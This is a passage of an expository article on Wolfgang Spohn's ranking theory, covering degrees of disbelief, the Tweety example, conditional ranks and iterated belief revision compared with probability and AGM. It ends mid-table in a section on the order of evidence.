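# Ranking theory: representing uncertainty by degrees of disbelief instead of probabilities

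## Why one might want degrees of belief that are not probabilities

Ranking theory is a formal theory of belief in epistemology, developed by the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in the 1980s. It assigns each proposition a rank, a whole number or infinity, that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it or, equivalently, how much its truth would surprise her. Rank 0 means she does not disbelieve the proposition at all, higher ranks mean stronger disbelief, and infinity means she rules it out altogether.

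Probability is the usual measure of uncertainty. It has precise laws, a rule for learning from evidence and a well-developed theory of decision, so a second scale needs some justification. Defenders of such a scale argue that people often have no way to arrive at exact probabilities, and that even exact probabilities do not explain what it is to hold something true.

### Propositions and probabilities

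Ranks and probabilities both apply to propositions. A proposition is a set of possibilities, namely those in which a given sentence is true. Exactly one possibility is actual, and each possibility has to settle only the questions of interest. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, someone who wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna can ignore whether the mayor will be left-handed. "Not A" contains the possibilities outside A, "A and B" contains those in both A and B, and "A or B" contains those in at least one of them. B follows from A if every possibility in A is also in B.

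Suppose a commuter wonders whether it will rain tomorrow and whether her train will be late. There are four possibilities, and she gives them these probabilities:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Dry** | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Probabilities are never negative, and over all the possibilities they add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum over the possibilities in it, so rain has probability 0.40 and a late train 0.26. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that falls within B:

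P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0.

A late train has probability 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5 given rain and 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1 given dry weather. If the commuter sees rain, she should raise her probability for a late train from 0.26 to 0.5 under conditionalization, the standard rule.

Huber's *Belief and Degrees of Belief* describes a common way to measure a person's degree of belief in a proposition, which is to ask for the highest price she would pay for a bet that returns 1 euro if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. This also gives an argument that her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. If her prices break those laws, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together lose her money whatever happens.

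### Plain belief

People usually say that the shop is shut or that the minister lied, without giving a probability. Such an unqualified assertion expresses a plain belief, meaning that the speaker takes the proposition to be true. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (that is, believe its negation) or suspend judgment.

Plain belief does not require certainty. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, imagines someone who believes that Angela Merkel will again become German chancellor but hesitates when a friend asks whether he really believes it. He still believes it, though weakly. Confidence alone is not enough for belief either. Michael Titelbaum, in his chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), reports being more confident than not that he will go to his office the next day, without believing that he will.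 Beliefs also differ from degrees of belief in that they can be true, as Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn point out in *Ranking Theory*. Rain tomorrow would make the belief that it will rain true, but it would not make a confidence of 0.4 true or false.

Philosophers traditionally require a rational person's beliefs to be consistent and deductively closed. Her beliefs are consistent if there is at least one possibility in which they are all true. They are deductively closed if she believes everything that follows from them taken together, so if she believes A and believes B, she also believes "A and B". If her beliefs meet both requirements, the possibilities compatible with everything she believes form a non-empty set, and she believes exactly the propositions that are true in every possibility in that set.

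Critics have objected that closure requires a person to believe everything that follows from her beliefs, which no human being can do. Kern-Isberner and colleagues answer that closure applies to what a person is disposed to accept, since nobody's passing thoughts could be closed. In *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, the 1988 paper that introduced the theory in English, Spohn replied that treating propositions as the objects of belief already assumes logical perfection. Anyone who believes propositions in this sense must recognise when two sentences have the same content, which takes perfect logical knowledge. Probability theory makes the same assumption, because it gives logically equivalent sentences the same number.

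This is a fair answer to the complaint that people are imperfect logicians, but it doesn't address the objection that even a perfect logician may believe A and believe B without believing their conjunction. That objection arises as soon as one tries to explain belief by probability.

### Belief as high probability

The simplest way to explain belief in terms of probability is to equate it with probability 1. This delivers consistency and closure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three objections by Jonathan Roorda. First, a person may believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States and still be more certain that Fillmore either was or was not a president, yet both would have to get probability 1. Second, she would have to accept a bet that wins her a dollar if Fillmore was the thirteenth president and loses her a million if he was not. Third,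 she could never change her mind, because conditionalization on any evidence of positive probability leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

The natural fallback is the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, which says that a person believes any proposition whose probability passes some threshold below 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the commuter gives probability 0.94 to the station café being open tomorrow and 0.94 to her colleague being at work. She then believes both propositions. But if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.88, which is below the threshold. She therefore doesn't believe their conjunction, so her beliefs are not closed under conjunction.

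A stricter threshold does not help. For any threshold t below 1, two independent propositions each exceed t while their conjunction falls below it whenever their common probability lies between t and the square root of t. At a threshold of 0.99, for example, two independent propositions with probability 0.994 each have a conjunction with probability about 0.988. The problem gets worse with more propositions. At a threshold of 0.9, the conjunction of eleven independent propositions falls below the threshold even if each has probability 0.99. In the lottery and preface paradoxes, such small doubts accumulate until a person's beliefs contradict one another.

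Philosophers disagree about what to give up. Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, gave up closure, holding that a rational person need not believe the conjunction of her beliefs. Richard Jeffrey was ready to replace talk of plain belief, which he considered a vestige, with talk of probabilities and preferences. Hannes Leitgeb kept closure and still tied belief to probability, but he required more than a high probability. On his view, a believed proposition must stay probable, at the least more probable than not, when the person learns anything that does not contradict what she already believes.

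Leitgeb's condition restores closure, but it can leave a person with hardly any beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin. A doctor thinks that her patient will survive exactly one month with probability 1/2, exactly two months with probability 1/4, exactly three with probability 1/8, and so on. Her probability that he will survive at most twelve months is therefore above 0.999. Suppose that this is the strongest thing she believes. If she then learns that he will survive at least twelve months, which is compatible with her belief, the probability of that belief falls to 1/2, and it is no longer more probable than its negation. The same problem arises for every other number of months, so the condition does not allow her to believe anything of substance about how long he has.

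Spohn drew a more radical lesson. Conjunction works so differently for belief and for probability that he saw little hope of reducing belief to probability, and he proposed to develop a theory of belief in its own right. This motive is weaker for those who follow Kyburg in rejecting closure, because they can keep the threshold and have much less need of ranks. But rejecting closure has the drawback that a person can accept every premise of a valid argument, see that it is valid, and still be free not to accept its conclusion.

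### Not knowing the probabilities

All of this would hold even if people had exact probabilities for everything, but often they do not. The classic discussion of this problem comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure because the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, and "uncertainty" for the rest. When uncertainty cannot be measured, the usual reason is that the situation is so nearly unique that no one can assemble such a group.

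Knight illustrates the contrast with examples in an earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. The chance of rolling a six with a perfect die can be calculated, and it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to find out. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can do neither. He can only form an estimate, and Knight held that it is meaningless to speak of calculating the probability that the estimate is wrong, or of determining it from past cases. Knight thought that most conduct, in business and outside it, is like this, though he allowed that the cases shade into one another, with few at either extreme.

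Giving the alternatives equal probabilities does not distinguish a person who knows nothing about them from one who knows that their chances are equal. In Huber's example, Sophia has no idea whether Schilcher, an Austrian wine, is red or white, so she gives each colour a probability of 0.5. She also gives 0.5 to heads on a coin that she knows to be fair. In *What I Disbelieve*, a psychological study of ranks, Go and Anderson (2026) make the related point, taken from the economist John Maynard Keynes, that a person who has been indoors all day and knows nothing about the weather has not thereby learned that the possibilities are equally probable.

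Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty does not by itself show that uncertainty needs something other than probability. Knight observed that a manufacturer will form some degree of confidence in his estimate, and that how he acts depends on it. He even held that in an isolated decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Economists have mostly read him as denying that numerical probabilities apply to uncertainty at all. Spohn reads him more cautiously. Knight called the manufacturer's estimate a third type of probability judgment, and Spohn guesses that he did so only because he had no other model available. Known chances obey the laws of probability, so risk must have a probabilistic model. Spohn finds no argument in Knight that uncertainty must have one too, and concludes that it need not.

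That conclusion allows for ranks but does not favor them over other alternatives to probabilities. Huber notes that intervals can also handle the wine example. Sophia would give "Schilcher is white" the whole interval from 0 to 1 and heads exactly 0.5, which distinguishes ignorance from known chances while staying close to probability. Ranks alone do not distinguish the two, since she disbelieves neither red nor white, neither heads nor tails, and all four get rank 0. But ranks do provide a neutral starting point. A person with no opinion can give rank 0 to every proposition that is not contradictory, whereas equal probabilities for the six faces of a die make "the roll is more than one" five times as probable as its negation.

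Spohn calls ranking theory "Janus-faced" because it can be understood in two ways. It can serve as one model of uncertainty among several, for use where exact probabilities are missing. It should then be judged by whether ranks are easier to obtain than probabilities and lead to conclusions nearly as good. Spohn prefers to see it as a theory of taking things to be true. In that role it has to get the logic of belief right, and it would still be needed even if we had perfect statistics.

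### Grading possibilities by surprise

A theory of plain belief still needs degrees, because people have to change their minds. In an example that opens Huber's handbook chapter *Ranking Theory*, Sophia believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny, and that weather forecasts never err. Then she learns that the forecast is for rain on both days. She must give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief about forecasts. Which one depends on which she holds more firmly, and a list of her beliefs does not include that information.

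Ranking theory grades possibilities by how surprising each would be, and derives both a person's beliefs and their firmness from this single grading. The economist George Shackle had already used the idea in 1949. At least one possibility must be wholly unsurprising, because one of them is actual and a person cannot consistently disbelieve them all. She believes whatever holds in every unsurprising possibility. If A and B each hold in all of these, then "A and B" does too, so closure never fails, however many beliefs she combines. Suppose the commuter would be surprised only by a dry day with a late train. She then has no opinion about whether it will rain, but she believes that it will rain or the train will be on time. If she later learns that the day is dry and the train late, she rules out every unsurprising possibility and falls back on the least surprising of those that remain.

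## How ranks grade disbelief

A ranking function gives every possibility a whole-number rank, and at least one possibility must have rank 0. The commuter, for example, might give rank 1 to a dry day with a late train and rank 0 to the other three possibilities.

The rank of a proposition A, written κ(A), is the smallest rank among the possibilities in A. "The train is late" contains two possibilities, a rainy day with rank 0 and a dry day with rank 1, so its rank is 0. A late train would not surprise the commuter, because it could happen on a rainy day, when a late train is unsurprising. "The day is dry and the train is late" contains only the possibility with rank 1, so its rank is 1. A contradiction contains no possibilities and has rank infinity.

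Spohn compares a proposition to a team whose members are possibilities. The proposition's probability is like the team's total weight, while its rank is like the place of the team's best runner. The other runners still matter, because if the best one falls back, the next best determines the team's place.

### The minimum rule and the law of negation

The least surprising possibility in "A or B" must lie in A or in B. This gives the minimum rule:

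κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}.

The proposition "A or not-A" contains every possibility, and at least one possibility has rank 0, so the proposition has rank 0. By the minimum rule, at least one of κ(A) and κ(not-A) must be 0. This is the law of negation, and it means that a person never disbelieves both A and not-A.

A and not-A can both have rank 0, as with the commuter and rain. Ranks differ from probabilities here, since the probability of A fixes the probability of not-A. If κ(A) is 0, the person does not disbelieve A, but she may either believe it or have no opinion.

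One can also assign ranks directly to propositions. The axioms are then the minimum rule, rank infinity for the contradiction and rank 0 for the proposition that contains every possibility. Huber argues in *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages* that this is closer to what people can do. For example, he strongly disbelieves that a bottle of Schilcher costs less than 1 euro, although he doesn't know enough about wine to list the possibilities.

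The two approaches agree when there are finitely many possibilities, but they can differ when there are infinitely many. Huber gives an example in which the possibilities are the real numbers, and the propositions are the sets that are countable (one can list their members one after another) or that leave out only countably many numbers. Every non-empty countable set has rank 1 and every uncountable set has rank 0. This satisfies the axioms, but each single number has rank 1, so no possibility has rank 0. Huber also proved that if the propositions are those expressed by sentences of an ordinary logical language, suitable ranks for the possibilities always exist, although some possibilities may need rank infinity.

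Ranks are whole numbers so that the minimum rule extends to infinitely many propositions at once. Any collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, whereas the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on has none.

### Firmness and the threshold for belief

A person believes A if she disbelieves its negation, that is, if κ(not-A) is greater than 0. The size of κ(not-A) is the firmness of her belief. The two-sided rank expresses belief and disbelief in one number:

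τ(A) = κ(not-A) − κ(A).

It is positive if she believes A, negative if she disbelieves A, and 0 if she does neither.

The minimum rule also determines how firmly she believes a conjunction. "A and B" is false if A or B is false, so its firmness is the rank of "not-A or not-B", which is the smaller of A's and B's firmnesses. If she believes A with firmness 3 and B with firmness 2, she believes "A and B" with firmness 2. A conjunction of any number of her beliefs is as firm as the least firm of them.

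Spohn (2009) remarks in *A Survey of Ranking Theory* that it looks unfair for belief and disbelief to have endless ranges while suspended judgment has only the number 0. He therefore allows a threshold z of 0 or higher. A person believes A if τ(A) is greater than z, disbelieves A if τ(A) is less than −z, and otherwise suspends judgment. A higher threshold corresponds to a stricter sense of "believe". For example, the hesitant believer in Merkel's re-election may count as believing it under a low threshold but not under a higher one.

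Beliefs remain consistent and closed under conjunction at every threshold of firmness. If the firmness of A and the firmness of B both exceed z, so does the firmness of their conjunction, which is the smaller of the two. Probability thresholds lack this property. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that the axioms for ranks are equivalent to requiring that beliefs be consistent and deductively closed at every threshold.

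### The Tweety example

Kern-Isberner and colleagues illustrate the theory with Tweety, about whom a person knows nothing except the name. Tweety may or may not be a bird, may or may not be a penguin, and may or may not fly. This makes eight possibilities, including penguins that are not birds. The person gives them these ranks:

| | Bird, not penguin | Bird and penguin | Neither | Penguin, not bird |
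|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flies** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| **Does not fly** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Spohn chose the numbers because they seemed plausible, just as one would have to choose plausible probabilities for a probabilistic example.

Three possibilities have rank 0: a flying bird that is not a penguin, a flying thing that is neither a bird nor a penguin, and a flightless thing that is neither. The person believes whatever holds in all three. She has no opinion on whether Tweety is a bird, because "bird" and "not a bird" each contain a possibility with rank 0. For the same reason, she has no opinion on whether Tweety flies. The smallest rank among the four penguin possibilities is 1, so she disbelieves that Tweety is a penguin and believes with firmness 1 that it is not.

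She also believes some conditionals. Logicians call "if A, then B" a material conditional when it means no more than "not-A or B". It is false only if A is true and B is false, so she believes it with a firmness equal to the rank of "A and not-B". She believes "if Tweety is a penguin, it is a bird" with firmness 8, because "Tweety is a penguin and not a bird" has rank 8. She believes "if Tweety is a penguin, it does not fly" with firmness 4, and "if Tweety is a penguin, it flies" with firmness 1. She can believe both conditionals about flying because she believes that Tweety is not a penguin, in which case both are true.

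Raising the threshold to 1 removes the weakest of these beliefs. She then takes seriously the possibility that Tweety is a flightless penguin, which has rank 1, so she suspends judgment on whether Tweety is a penguin and no longer believes that it flies if it is one. She still believes that if it is a penguin, it is a bird and does not fly.

### Conditional ranks

Beliefs in material conditionals do not show what the person would expect of a penguin. For this she needs conditional ranks. The conditional rank of B given A is the further surprise of B once she has granted A:

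κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), provided κ(A) is finite.

To calculate it, she looks only at the possibilities in A and subtracts the smallest of their ranks from all of them. At least one possibility in A then has rank 0, so the result is again a ranking function. For Tweety this gives:

| Given that Tweety is | Conditional rank | Conditional belief |
|---|---|---|
| a bird | κ(does not fly) = 1 − 0 = 1 | It flies |
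| a bird but not a penguin | κ(does not fly) = 2 − 0 = 2 | It flies |
| a penguin | κ(flies) = 4 − 1 = 3 | It does not fly |
| a penguin but not a bird | κ(flies) = 11 − 8 = 3 | It does not fly |
| a penguin | κ(not a bird) = 8 − 1 = 7 | It is a bird |

The person expects a bird to fly and a penguin not to, although she is sure that penguins are birds. The conditional rank of not flying, given that Tweety is a penguin, is 1 − 1 = 0. Her belief in "if it is a penguin, it flies" therefore depends entirely on her belief that it is not a penguin. By Spohn's general law, the firmness of a material conditional "if A, then B" is κ(A), the degree to which she disbelieves A, plus the firmness with which she believes B given A. The sum is 1 + 0 = 1 for "if it is a penguin, it flies" and 1 + 3 = 4 for "if it is a penguin, it does not fly".

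Rearranging the definition gives a rule for conjunctions:

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A).

Her rank for Tweety being a penguin is 1, and her rank for it flying, given that it is a penguin, is 3. Adding these gives rank 4 for Tweety being a flying penguin. The corresponding rule for probabilities multiplies P(A) by P(B | A) to get P(A and B).

Because conditional ranks form a ranking function, they obey their own law of negation, under which the person never disbelieves both B and not-B given A. Spohn prefers to start from this conditional law and derive the minimum rule from it. Given "A or B", she cannot consistently disbelieve both A and B, so at least one of them has conditional rank 0 and therefore the same unconditional rank as "A or B". The other cannot have a lower rank, since conditional ranks are never negative. The rank of "A or B" is therefore the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

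### Reasons and independence

Conditional ranks also make it possible to define what counts as a reason. A is a reason for B if the person believes B more firmly, or disbelieves it less, given A than given not-A:

τ(B | A) > τ(B | not-A), where τ(B | A) = κ(not-B | A) − κ(B | A).

Spohn distinguishes four kinds of reason according to whether these two numbers are positive or negative. The Tweety ranks contain an example of each:

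| Kind of reason | A | B | τ(B given A) | τ(B given not-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: she believes B given A but not otherwise | Penguin | Does not fly | 3 | 0 |
| Necessary: she disbelieves B unless A holds | Not a penguin | Flies | 0 | −3 |
| Additional: she believes B anyway, but more firmly given A | Not a bird | Not a penguin | 8 | 1 |
| Insufficient: she disbelieves B anyway, but less given A | Bird | Penguin | −1 | −8 |

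A reason can be both necessary and sufficient, but no other combination is possible.

If B follows logically from A, then A is a reason for B in this sense, as long as κ(A) and κ(not-B) are finite. But reasons, unlike logical consequences, do not always form chains. Tweety's being a penguin is a reason to think it is a bird, and its being a bird is a reason to think it flies, but its being a penguin is a reason to think it does not fly. If A is a reason for B, then B is also a reason for A. What counts as a reason here depends on one person's ranks, and Kern-Isberner and colleagues leave open how far a more objective notion of a reason is possible.

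Reasons affect ranks and probabilities differently. Suppose a second person has the same conditional ranks for Tweety's flying, whether or not Tweety is a penguin, but believes with firmness n that it is a penguin. His rank for "Tweety flies" is the smaller of n and 3, so his disbelief that Tweety flies grows rank by rank with his belief that it is a penguin, then stops at 3. Spohn likens this to a spring that stretches up to a stopping point. The probability that Tweety flies is instead an average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, which Spohn compares to a beam balance.

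A and B are independent if neither A nor not-A is a reason for B, so that τ(B | A) and τ(B | not-A) are equal. The rank of "A and B" is then κ(A) + κ(B), and the same holds when A, B or both are negated. Two propositions can also be independent given a third. Given that Tweety is a penguin, flying has conditional rank 3 whether or not Tweety is a bird, so being a bird is irrelevant to flying.

Independence cannot be usefully defined in terms of plain beliefs alone. Suppose B counted as independent of A whenever learning whether A is true would not change whether the person believes B. Whether Tweety is a penguin would then be independent of whether it is a bird, because she believes that Tweety is not a penguin in either case. Her ranks show that the two questions are dependent, because the firmness of this belief is 1 in one case and 8 in the other. Spohn objected in 1988 that the definition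 based on plain belief makes everything a person believes independent of everything on which she has no opinion.

### Shackle's potential surprise

The minimum rule is older than ranking theory. George Shackle stated it for degrees of "potential surprise" in his 1949 book *Expectation in Economics*. Earl and Littleboy (2014) recount in *Potential Surprise and Choice* that Shackle refused to weight the outcomes of a decision by their probabilities or to add up scores for mutually exclusive outcomes.

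Kwak explains in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory* why Shackle wanted a measure other than probability. Shackle thought that someone making a business decision can never list every possible future. Probabilities divide a fixed total among the possibilities on the list, so adding a new one means taking probability away from the others. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, and any number of rival hypotheses can have degree 0.

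Shackle had more trouble with conjunctions. His first rule made the surprise of "A and B" the larger of the surprise of A and the surprise of B. This cannot be right in general, since "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" are each unsurprising while their conjunction is impossible. As Spohn reconstructs it, Shackle's later rule was

y(A and B) = max{y(A), y(B | A)},

where y is the degree of potential surprise. Shackle never defined the conditional degree y(B | A).

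The Tweety ranks show how Spohn's sum differs from Shackle's maximum. "Penguin" has rank 1, and "not a bird" has conditional rank 7 given "penguin". Given both, flying has conditional rank 3. On Spohn's rule, a penguin that is not a bird has rank 1 + 7 = 8, and one that also flies has rank 8 + 3 = 11. On Shackle's rule, both have degree 7, so one cannot recover the surprise of flying from the two totals.

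Shackle considered adding degrees of surprise but chose the maximum because it was simpler and less unrealistic. Spohn suspects that Shackle wanted degrees of surprise to express only an order. That would be a serious reason to prefer the maximum, since applying it only requires knowing which of two surprises is greater. Adding ranks makes sense only if the distances between them mean something, so Spohn needs to explain how to measure those distances.

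### Other relatives of ranking theory

In *Ranking Functions, AGM Style*, Spohn reports that he was building on Peter Gärdenfors's early work on how beliefs change, and that he was only partly aware of his precursors when he submitted his work in 1983. He did not take his theory from Shackle. He called his functions "ordinal conditional functions", and the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl introduced the name "ranking functions" in 1996.

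The philosopher Isaac Levi had already taken up Shackle's axioms in the 1960s. In *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, Spohn writes that Levi used degrees of surprise to decide which beliefs to add, but held that giving up a belief needs a different kind of justification. Spohn uses the same ranks for both adding and giving up beliefs.

Another philosopher, L. Jonathan Cohen, called measures of this kind "Baconian", after Francis Bacon, to distinguish them from the "Pascalian" measures of ordinary probability theory. His degrees of inductive support behave like firmness in that the support for a conjunction is the smaller of the supports for its parts. Cohen did relate support to evidence, but he held that logically stronger evidence never supports a hypothesis less. Spohn rejects this principle, and the Tweety ranks violate it. Given that Tweety is a bird, the person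 believes with firmness 1 that Tweety flies, but given the stronger evidence that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, the person does not believe it.

Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh began in 1978 and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, uses a scale from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. Setting the possibility of A to 2^(−κ(A)) converts ranks to this scale, so rank 0 becomes 1 and rank infinity becomes 0.

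Conditional possibility has two main definitions. One uses only the order of the degrees. The possibility of B given A equals the possibility of "A and B" if that is lower than the possibility of A, and equals 1 otherwise. In terms of ranks, flying would then have conditional rank 11 instead of 3 given a penguin that is not a bird, because the person would count the surprise of such a creature again after already assuming it exists. The other definition divides the possibility of "A and B" by the possibility of A, which corresponds exactly to subtracting ranks.

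If conditional possibility is defined by division, possibility theory is formally equivalent to ranking theory and can express Spohn's conditional ranks. Spohn objects that the founders of possibility theory deliberately left open what degrees of possibility measure, and so had little to guide them in choosing how to define conditional possibility.

Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence (1976) spreads a total weight of 1 over propositions instead of possibilities. If each of these propositions lies inside the next, Shafer calls the result a consonant belief function, and the degrees of doubt it yields obey Shackle's axioms. Spohn argues that ranking functions are not a special case of Shafer's theory, despite this similarity, because Dempster's rule, Shafer's way of combining evidence, can destroy the nesting.

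Suppose one piece of evidence puts weight 0.5 on "Tweety is a bird" and 0.5 on the proposition that contains every possibility. Another piece does the same for "Tweety flies". Each is consonant because one of its propositions lies inside the other. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights and puts 0.25 on each of four propositions: "bird and flies", "bird", "flies" and the proposition that contains every possibility. The combination is no longer consonant, because neither "bird" nor "flies" lies inside the other. Conditional ranks, by contrast, always form another ranking function, which a person can then condition on something else.

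## How ranks change when evidence arrives

Spohn introduced ranks to explain how a person can change her mind more than once. The standard theory of belief revision covers only a single change, and he argued that extending it to a series of changes requires numbers.

### One surprise after another

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. In AGM, a person has a set of beliefs ordered by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant she would be to give each one up. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that ordering possibilities from least to most surprising gives an equivalent theory. When the person learns A, she comes to believe whatever holds in all the least surprising of the possibilities in which A is true. If A is compatible with her beliefs, she keeps them all and adds A. If A contradicts them, the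 ordering determines which ones she gives up.

This is enough to handle Sophia's first surprise, the forecast of rain for both Tuesday and Wednesday. In Huber's continuation of the story, her belief that Wednesday will be sunny is less entrenched than her trust in forecasts, so she gives it up. But Tuesday turns out to be sunny, though she too had expected rain. She must now conclude either that forecasts sometimes err or that she misheard this one. Her choice depends on whether, after the first revision, her trust in forecasts is more entrenched than her belief that she heard this one correctly. AGM does not determine this, because its revision starts with beliefs and an entrenchment ordering but produces only new beliefs.

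Spohn called this problem grave and was surprised by how little attention it had attracted. He found only one explicit statement of it, which William Harper made in 1976 about probabilities.

### Two repairs that use only an ordering

One could fill the gap with a rule that derives a new ordering from the old one and the new information. Spohn considered two such rules. The first, now called lexicographic revision, moves all the A-possibilities ahead of all the others and keeps the order within each group. The second, now called natural revision, moves only the least surprising A-possibilities to the front and leaves everything else in place. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) lists both rules alongside ranking functions as approaches to repeated revision.

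Spohn objected that lexicographic revision makes a person accept new information too firmly and natural revision not firmly enough. Suppose the person who knew only Tweety's name learns that Tweety is a bird. Under both rules, she now believes that it is a flying bird and not a penguin. Next she learns that it does not fly. Under natural revision, the least surprising flightless possibility is that Tweety is neither a bird nor a penguin, so she stops believing that it is a bird. Under lexicographic revision, every kind of bird is now less surprising than anything that is not a bird, so she would sooner believe that Tweety is a flying penguin than that someone misinformed her about its being a bird. Spohn thought that only the most certain information could have this effect.

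Both rules also make the order of evidence matter where it should not. Suppose the commuter has no opinion about the rain or her train, so that all four possibilities are tied. One colleague tells her that it will rain and another that the train will be late. She then learns that exactly one of them was wrong. What she concludes depends on who spoke first:

| | Rain report came first | Late-train report came first |
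|---|---|---|
| **Lexicographic revision** | Dry, train late | Rain, train on time |
| **Natural revision** | Rain, train on time | Dry, train late |

Lexicographic revision favors the later report here, while natural revision favors the earlier one. Spohn accepted that order may matter when pieces of information conflict, but these two reports were compatible when they arrived, and compatible information should simply accumulate.

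Finally, a person cannot undo either kind of revision. For example, one person may have no opinion on whether Tweety is a bird, while another firmly believes that it is not. If they agree on the order among birds and on the order among non-birds, lexicographic revision by "bird" gives them the same ordering, from which neither can recover their original opinion. Natural revision loses information in a similar way. This complaint is weaker than the other two because Spohn assumed without argument that a theory should account for reversals.

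Spohn concluded that the input to a revision must include a degree of firmness, since neither the greatest nor the least firmness suits all evidence. He also concluded that a person's state must include the gaps between possibilities, since an ordering alone loses information when possibilities move and the gaps close up. Two people can then order the possibilities in the same way but place them different distances apart.

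### Ranking conditionalization

Suppose A and not-A both have finite rank, and evidence leads a person to believe A with firmness n. Her new rank for each possibility w is

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w,

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n if A is false in w.

The subtractions bring the best A-possibility and the best not-A-possibility to rank 0. Adding n then moves all the not-A-possibilities up together. For any proposition C, this gives

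κ′(C) = min{κ(C | A), κ(C | not-A) + n}.

Ranks conditional on A and on not-A stay as they were. Evidence that bears only on whether A is true gives her no reason to rearrange the possibilities within either group. The rule parallels one that Richard Jeffrey had proposed for evidence that changes the probability of A without making A certain:

P′(C) = P(C | A) × P′(A) + P(C | not-A) × P′(not-A).

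Kern-Isberner and colleagues apply the ranking rule twice to Tweety. First the person learns that Tweety is a bird and accepts this with firmness 2. "Bird" and "not a bird" both have rank 0, so she leaves the ranks of birds alone and raises the others by 2. Then she learns, to her surprise, that Tweety is a penguin, and accepts this with firmness 1. "Penguin" has rank 1 and "not a penguin" rank 0, so she lowers the penguins by 1 and raises everything else by 1. The last column below adds a third step, in which she gives up the belief that Tweety is a penguin:

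| Possibility | At first | After learning "bird" | After learning "penguin" | After giving up "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, not penguin, flies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird, not penguin, does not fly | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Bird and penguin, flies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Bird and penguin, does not fly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither, flies | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither, does not fly | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Penguin, not bird, flies | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
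| Penguin, not bird, does not fly | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

After learning "bird", she believes that Tweety is a flying bird and not a penguin. She has gained beliefs without losing any. After learning "penguin", she believes that Tweety is a flightless penguin, reversing two of her beliefs. She still believes that Tweety is a bird, and the firmness of that belief has risen from 2 to 3 because being a penguin is a reason for being a bird. She has a complete ranking function at every stage, so she can keep updating her beliefs as long as evidence arrives.

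Firmness also determines what she concludes in the case where the two ordering rules gave different results. If she accepts "bird" with firmness 2 and then learns that Tweety does not fly, she concludes that Tweety is a penguin. If she had accepted "bird" with firmness 1, she would be undecided about whether Tweety is a penguin or not a bird at all.

The rule also covers changes that we would not normally call learning A. If she already believes A with firmness m, an n greater than m strengthens her belief, and an n between 0 and m weakens it. If n is infinite, she becomes certain of A, and no later evidence can make her give it up.

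### Giving up a belief

If she believes A and sets n to 0, she gives up A without adopting its negation, which is called contraction. Suppose she decides that her source was wrong to be so confident about the penguin. She lowers the ranks of the possibilities in which Tweety is not a penguin by 1, so that the lowest rank among them is 0. She then has no opinion on whether Tweety is a penguin or whether it flies. She still believes that it is a bird, and that it flies if and only if it is not a penguin.

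Spohn observed that contraction in this sense has all the properties Gärdenfors had asked for. Spohn and Matthias Hild later used repeated contractions to measure ranks. AGM also requires that a person who gives up A and then accepts it again recover all the beliefs she lost. Ranks meet this requirement. If she accepts "penguin" again with firmness 1, she returns to the ranks she had before the contraction.

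The return is an instance of Spohn's reversibility theorem. Let κ(A) be 0 and κ(not-A) be a finite number m. If the person changes her firmness in A to any finite n and then back to m, she recovers all her old ranks. If she disbelieved A at the start, the same holds with A and not-A exchanged. She needs to know m, because the new ranks contain no record of it.

### Evidence about several alternatives

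Evidence may bear on more than one proposition and its negation. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be alternatives of which exactly one is true, and let the evidence give each Eᵢ a new rank nᵢ, with at least one of these ranks equal to 0. The rule then becomes

κ′(C) = minᵢ{κ(C | Eᵢ) + nᵢ}.

The alternatives have to be fine enough to capture everything the evidence directly affects. Huber illustrates this with a person who expects Sophia to drink white wine if there is any wine left, and red if there is only red. If told that only red is left, this person should keep the second expectation and drop the first, even though the news implies that there is wine left. The rule preserves ranks conditional on the chosen alternatives, which here are "only red wine is left" and its negation, but not every other conditional rank.

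### When the order of evidence matters

Spohn also proved a theorem about the order of evidence. Suppose "A and B", "A and not-B" and "B and not-A" all have rank 0 at the start, while "neither A nor B" has some rank r. A person who accepts A with firmness m and B with firmness n then reaches the same ranks in either order:

| | B | Not-B |
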